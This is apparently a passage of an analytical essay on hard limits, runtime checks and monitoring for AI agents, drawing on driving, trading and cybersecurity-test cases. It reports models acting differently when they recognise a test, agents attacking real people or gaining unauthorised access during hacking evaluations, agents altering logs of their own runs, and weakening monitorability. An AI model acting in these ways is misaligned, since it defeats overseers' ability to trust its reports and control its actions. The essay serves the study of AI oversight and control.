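The result depends heavily on how well the car behind can brake:

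| Braking the car behind can count on | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 91 m |
| 4 m/s² | 62 m |
| 6 m/s² | 32 m |
| 8 m/s² | 18 m |

If worn tyres reduce a car's braking from 4 to 3 m/s², it could keep the 62 metres required by the rule as programmed and still hit the car in front. A cautious value for b would increase the gap to 91 metres, but other drivers would keep moving into it.

The rule can serve as the switch in a Simplex design. A learned model drives while code compares the gap with the minimum distance. If the gap is too small, the code carries out the RSS "proper response", which here means braking at b or harder once the response time is over. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal safety proofs for cars that respond this way, whether they are travelling in the same direction or towards each other. Hobbs and colleagues list research systems that use runtime assurance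 for lane keeping and lane changes.

The proofs assume the distance and speeds are correct. In a self-driving car, a learned vision system often supplies these values, just as a model supplied the reason for a cancellation in the airline example. If the vision system doesn't detect the car in front, the rule has no gap to check.

### Trading limits outside the trading program

A faulty trading program can bankrupt a firm faster than its staff can react. Since 2011, Rule 15c3-5 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required brokers with direct access to an exchange to have risk controls. These must be reasonably designed to block erroneous orders, and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, before they reach the market. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010), the rule's final text, requires the broker to have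 direct and exclusive control of them, with limited exceptions, so a customer who trades through the broker generally can't loosen them.

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of US share trading. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm lost over $460 million on 1 August 2012. Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings.

Knight's order router, a program called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In late July, a technician installed new code on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth, which still contained a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the flag that had once activated that function. The old function was supposed to stop when it had filled an order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the shares and had never retested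 the function.

On 1 August, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, which kept sending new orders for each one. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks and built up unwanted positions of roughly $6.65 billion.

Knight had several safeguards, but none of them stopped the router:

- It checked orders before they reached SMARS, but it didn't compare what came out with what had gone in.
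- A cap on prices didn't apply to these 212 orders, because Knight had received them before the market opened.
- The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it didn't block any orders.
- A monitoring program showed the growing positions but not the limits, so staff had to know the limits themselves. It also ran late when trading was heavy.
- Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in SMARS. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

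The $2 million limit was what Handschuh and colleagues call a Decorative Check, because nothing depended on its result. At that morning's average rate, the positions grew by about $2.5 million a second. A limit that blocked further orders could have stopped the router almost at once, while a person would barely have had time to read the number. Knight knew how to build such a control, because one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

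SMARS was ordinary code, not a learned model, so the case isn't evidence about whether models trade badly. It does show that a legal duty to have hard limits doesn't ensure that they work, because the market access rule had been in force for about a year.

### What makes these limits possible

Such limits work when instruments or records can measure the system's state, a fallback is known to be safe, and there are only a few physical or financial limits.

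| System | What it measures | Limit | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Position, speed and angle of the aircraft | The terrain | Level the wings and pull up |
| Shielded robot | Battery charge and distance to the charger | An empty battery | Return to the charger |
| Self-driving car | Both cars' speeds and the gap between them | The minimum following distance | Brake |
| Broker | Orders and positions | Capital | Stop sending orders |

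A language agent that makes payments can nearly meet these conditions, but there is no obvious way to measure how close an agent that writes a medical summary is to doing harm.

A safe fallback can be harder to find than it appears from the table. A broker that stops sending orders still owns what it has bought, and Knight's loss came from positions it already held. The limit therefore has to act while the firm can still afford to sell its positions, just as the car has to brake while it still has room to stop.

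Adding limits can also create conflicts. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and also about to leave its permitted airspace. If separate systems enforce the two limits, the aircraft may avoid the ground by leaving that airspace. Someone has to decide in advance which limit takes priority, or build a single system that looks for a manoeuvre satisfying both, which costs much more and takes longer. Engineers can work through the possible conflicts between two limits one by one, but the airline's 51 requirements form 1,275 pairs to consider.

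## Can fixed rules help people oversee agents more capable than themselves?

The engineers who designed the F-16's ground-collision system only had to know when the aircraft could still pull up, not how to fly better than its pilots. Similarly, a manager who can't follow an agent's reasoning can still cap the refunds it issues. The cap doesn't depend on the agent's intentions or on any test of its behaviour. Not relying on such tests matters more now because they are becoming less informative.

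### When a model recognises a test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests new models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) starts by acknowledging that developers can't yet guarantee how their agents will behave. Testing should provide that assurance, but models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings.

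A model can suspect that it is being tested and still behave as usual. Anthropic therefore examined the model's internal state for signs that the suspicion had affected a choice. It found them in 43% of its automated audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic doesn't report the size or direction of the effect, so readers can't tell how far to discount the other safety results.

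A small experiment suggests that telling a model its behaviour is being measured can change that behaviour substantially. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, the more restricted version of the same model, a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task measured agents' behaviour. The previous version, Fable 5.1, took it in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. An evaluator who used only the labelled task would have underestimated Fable 5.2's rate almost fivefold. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls the result tentative.

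If models often act differently when they recognise a test, the usual statistics are unreliable. The estimate that the disaster rate could still be as high as about 3/n after n clean runs assumes that those runs resemble real use. Even a million clean runs don't support that estimate if the model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a system capable of both deception and recognising tests could appear benign in evaluations and behave differently afterwards. It wants outside evaluators to have access to models' internals.

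A model can also do harm because it believes that nothing around it is real. In July 2026, AISI discovered that agents had acted against real people during its tests of hacking skills, for which it had deliberately given them internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports 9 such runs out of 43 for an earlier model, Mythos 5. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model tried to get malicious code into software that an outsider maintained. No real-world harm resulted.

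Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when they asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. So a model's correct answer that an action would be harmful is weak evidence that it will refrain from that action. AISI concluded that test environments "must prevent models from causing harm regardless of whether they behave as expected".

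The main alternative to a fixed limit is a monitor, often a second model that reads the agent's actions and written reasoning. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, in *Loss of Oversight*, drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how such oversight might weaken. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties this oversight relies on were weakening, some faster than they had expected. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The earlier models in the comparison could solve only problems that would take such a student at most six minutes.

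A monitor can read less of a model's reasoning when the model needs to write less of it down. This doesn't affect a rule that caps payments, because the rule checks only the amount. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning.

### What a guarantee depends on

Like the proof behind *LeanGuard*, any such guarantee rests on three conditions:

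- **Complete mediation.** Every consequential action passes through the check.
- **True observations.** The facts that the check reads are correct.
- **A specification that covers the harm.** The written rule forbids everything that people need it to prevent.

If m, o and s are the chances that each of these fails, the chance that at least one fails is no more than m + o + s. If a company estimates them at 1%, 1% and 5%, its guarantee may fail to apply in up to 7% of cases, and a better proof of the rule's code won't lower that figure. The question is how m, o and s change as agents become more capable.

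### Agents that can run any command

Nobody can list in advance everything an agent with a command line might do, since it can run a program it has just written. *LeanGuard* blocks any tool whose effects it can't model. Such tools, including general shell commands, accounted for 13% of the calls it stopped in simulated attacks. Blocking them preserves the guarantee, but an agent that can't use a command line is of little use for programming or running servers.

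Another approach is to control the channels through which a command can have an effect, rather than evaluate the command itself. The operating system decides which files the agent can change, a network filter decides which addresses it can reach, and a separate program holds the passwords. Nobody then has to understand the command, but someone has to know all the channels and check that the ones meant to be closed are closed.

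Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the models connected. Complete mediation failed because the barrier was missing, and the operators were also mistaken about their own system.

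To find the affected runs afterwards, Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, but missed a set of runs that also had internet access and contained the fourth incident. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar severity. It would have taken far less work to write code that tried to reach an outside address before each run and blocked the run if the attempt succeeded.

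An agent can also act through people. If it can't shut down a server, its report may still persuade an engineer to do so. Attacks that do their harm through the agent's text succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel runs with *LeanGuard*, compared with 41.0% without it. A more capable agent will probably write more persuasive reports, so this gap in complete mediation is likely to widen. Engineers can narrow it by checking evidence that the agent didn't write.

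### Permitted steps that add up to harm

Suppose one rule lets an agent delete a database if a backup exists, and another lets it delete backups older than 30 days. A retired database has a single backup, now 31 days old. The agent, which is only tidying up, deletes the database and then the backup. Each deletion passes its check, but together they destroy the data.

The airline agent can call its 16 functions in about 1.1 trillion (16¹⁰) different ten-step sequences, even before counting the arguments, so testing them all is impractical. It is better to write a rule requiring every action to preserve a condition, such as having at least one usable copy of all data. Code checks whether the condition would still hold after the proposed step, so the order of the earlier steps doesn't matter. Cumulative caps work the same way. A daily cap of $5,000 stops the agent after ten $500 transfers, even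 though each transfer is permitted on its own.

Some harms have no quantity that a fixed rule could track. An agent that words job adverts, sorts applications and schedules interviews could disadvantage older applicants through hundreds of small choices, each acceptable by itself. A company can compare hiring rates by age afterwards, but there is no single step for a rule to block.

A complete specification is probably the hardest of the three conditions to maintain as agents improve. A better agent completes longer tasks and finds combinations of actions that the rules' author never considered, often because those combinations are efficient. A rule that permits only listed actions works better than one that forbids listed dangers, because it blocks anything unfamiliar. But it also blocks the unfamiliar solutions that were the reason for using a very capable agent.

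### Agents that write their own checks

AI agents increasingly write the software that surrounds them. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* points out that developers used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to help debug the systems that evaluated them. A misaligned model could use this opportunity to sabotage its own tests, and an ordinary mistake could also weaken them.

Hong and colleagues argue that a check offers no guarantee if a language model generates its rules, even when ordinary code enforces them. This is right as long as nobody verifies what the model wrote, but people can verify a proof without trusting its author. If a person has written the requirement, an agent can supply the code and a proof that the code meets it, and a small, well-tested program can check the proof. *LeanGuard* has a script that rejects any proof that relies on a gap or an unapproved assumption.

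People must still be able to read and judge the requirement itself, because an agent that writes the requirement can satisfy it perfectly and protect nobody. The agent therefore must not control the files that define the rules, the records the rules use, or the program that enforces them. It can safely propose changes, or add restrictions that apply only to itself, as in Zheng and colleagues' system for coding agents.

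### Proving that an AI system is safe

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of proof from tool calls to the effects of AI systems on the world. In this design, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification within the world model. The proof can bound the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds related work, and its *Funded projects* lists teams in formal verification and the mathematics behind it.

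In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objected that a proof applies to a model of the world and not to the world itself. Nobody can model human biology or a whole society in enough detail to prove that an action will harm no one. A proven bound of one in a million on the chance of harm gives little assurance if the world model has a one-in-ten chance of omitting something important.

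Language models have become much better at writing computer-checked proofs since 2024, which makes the verifier easier to build. Dickson's objection still stands because it is about the world model, but it is much weaker where the relevant world is small and a computer already records it. *LeanGuard* works in such a world, a company's database, and can search for a safe alternative to a call it has refused. In 88 of 252 refusals caused by a wrong value in the call, the search found a similar call and proved that the policy allowed it, typically in two milliseconds. Most of these corrections sent a refund to the original payment method. The researchers ran the search on recorded conversations, so nobody yet knows how much it would help a working agent.

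### Limits inside the model

AI companies also try to train limits into the model. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) mostly explains the reasons for good conduct but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. When aims conflict, Claude should generally prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) bases its guidance on faithfulness to human intent, within firm boundaries that the company sets. OpenAI reasons that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

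Training can shape a model's behavior where no coded rule applies. A model that cares about fairness might notice the combined effect of its hiring choices, and an honest one won't write a misleading report to an engineer. Limits learned in training also stay with the model wherever it runs, including on a badly configured network.

But it works only if the training has worked, which developers check largely by testing behaviour. In its constitution, Anthropic asks for the same conduct "whether or not you think you're being tested or observed". The drop from 34% to 7% in peralice's experiment shows that a model Anthropic trained did not meet that standard.

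Anthropic doesn't rely on training alone either. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable, separate classifiers block high-risk hacking tasks and most biology research, and an older Claude model answers instead. The classifiers are learned models, so they can err, but they don't depend on Fable's judgement.

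Two limits work best together when they fail for different reasons. A cap on payments and a trained reluctance to steal have very little in common, so they make a better pair than two models trained on similar data. A situation that neither the trainers nor the rules' author foresaw can still defeat both training and an outside check.

### A capable model with few tools

Hong and colleagues favour agents built for one field. These agents have a narrow set of tools, but their model need not be narrow. An airline can run its agent on the most capable model available and still give it only 16 functions, so a better model will understand customers better without gaining any new power over the database.

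Limiting an agent to a fixed list of functions is the most dependable of the positions, because it makes complete mediation and a full specification achievable with ordinary engineering. It also sacrifices the most usefulness. Companies want agents that investigate unfamiliar problems, and for that work a fixed list is either too short to be useful or so general that it amounts to a command line. Even a narrow agent can mislead the people it talks to. The narrow design is clearly the better choice for refunds and payments, but it can't cover everything people will want from capable agents.

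### An agent that runs a company's servers

A company with 200 servers that process payments might use an agent to diagnose faults. It needs a command line to do this, so the agent can't be narrow, but the company can still divide up the decisions.

| Decision | Where it belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting data | Fixed rule: a 48-hour delay, and one backup beyond the agent's reach | The loss is permanent, and waiting costs little |
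| Renting extra machines | Fixed rule: at most $2,000 a day | Code can add up the cost |
| Contacting outside systems | Fixed rule: a list of permitted addresses | All traffic can pass through one filter |
| Installing a new version | Fixed rule: ten servers first, then the rest | The old version is a safe fallback |
| Changing the agent's permissions or rules | Person | The agent could otherwise loosen every other limit |
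| Taking payments offline during a suspected break-in | Person | Either choice may do serious harm, and no record settles which is worse |
| Finding the cause of a fault | Model, with monitoring | Nobody can write the steps in advance |
| Writing a repair | Model, with monitoring | Tests cover only some of the possible mistakes |

At three in the morning, payment processing slows down. The agent reads the logs and finds that a disk is almost full. It asks to delete an old volume, but the rule delays the deletion for 48 hours, so the agent rents a larger disk for $40 a day, which the spending cap allows. None of this wakes an engineer, which matters because an engineer who gets twenty requests a night will soon approve them without reading them.

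The agent then writes a repair for the program that filled the disk, and code installs it on ten servers. Suppose the repair is faulty and every payment on those servers fails. The network equipment, which the agent can't alter, counts the failures, and after two minutes code restores the old version. If the company handles 60,000 payments a minute, about 6,000 fail. If the repair had been installed on every server at once, 120,000 would have failed.

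Suppose the repair instead rounds every payment down to the nearest dollar. No payment fails, so the failure count stays normal and the rule lets the new version spread to all 200 servers. Complete mediation held and the observations were true, but the specification covered only failed payments, not incorrect amounts. The company could add a rule that compares each amount with the customer's order, if someone thinks of it beforehand. Otherwise, monitoring has to catch the mistake, for instance when a second model reads the repair or an engineer checks a sample of payments.

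AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. To make an agent monitorable, the operating system must produce the server logs and send them somewhere the agent can't edit them. This precaution is reasonable because OpenAI has reported that some of its agents tried to alter records of their own runs. Verma's *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) argues that people can't contain what they can't see, and that the ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept up with what models can do.

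AISI combined both kinds of protection after its own incident. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest hacking tests, then tightened the limits on internet access, began monitoring runs as they happen and reconsidered its test design. The server company can also set limits first, because they cap the damage from whatever the monitoring misses. It can then plant faulty repairs among the real ones and count how many the monitoring catches. If too many get through, it should let the agent diagnose faults but have an engineer write the repairs.
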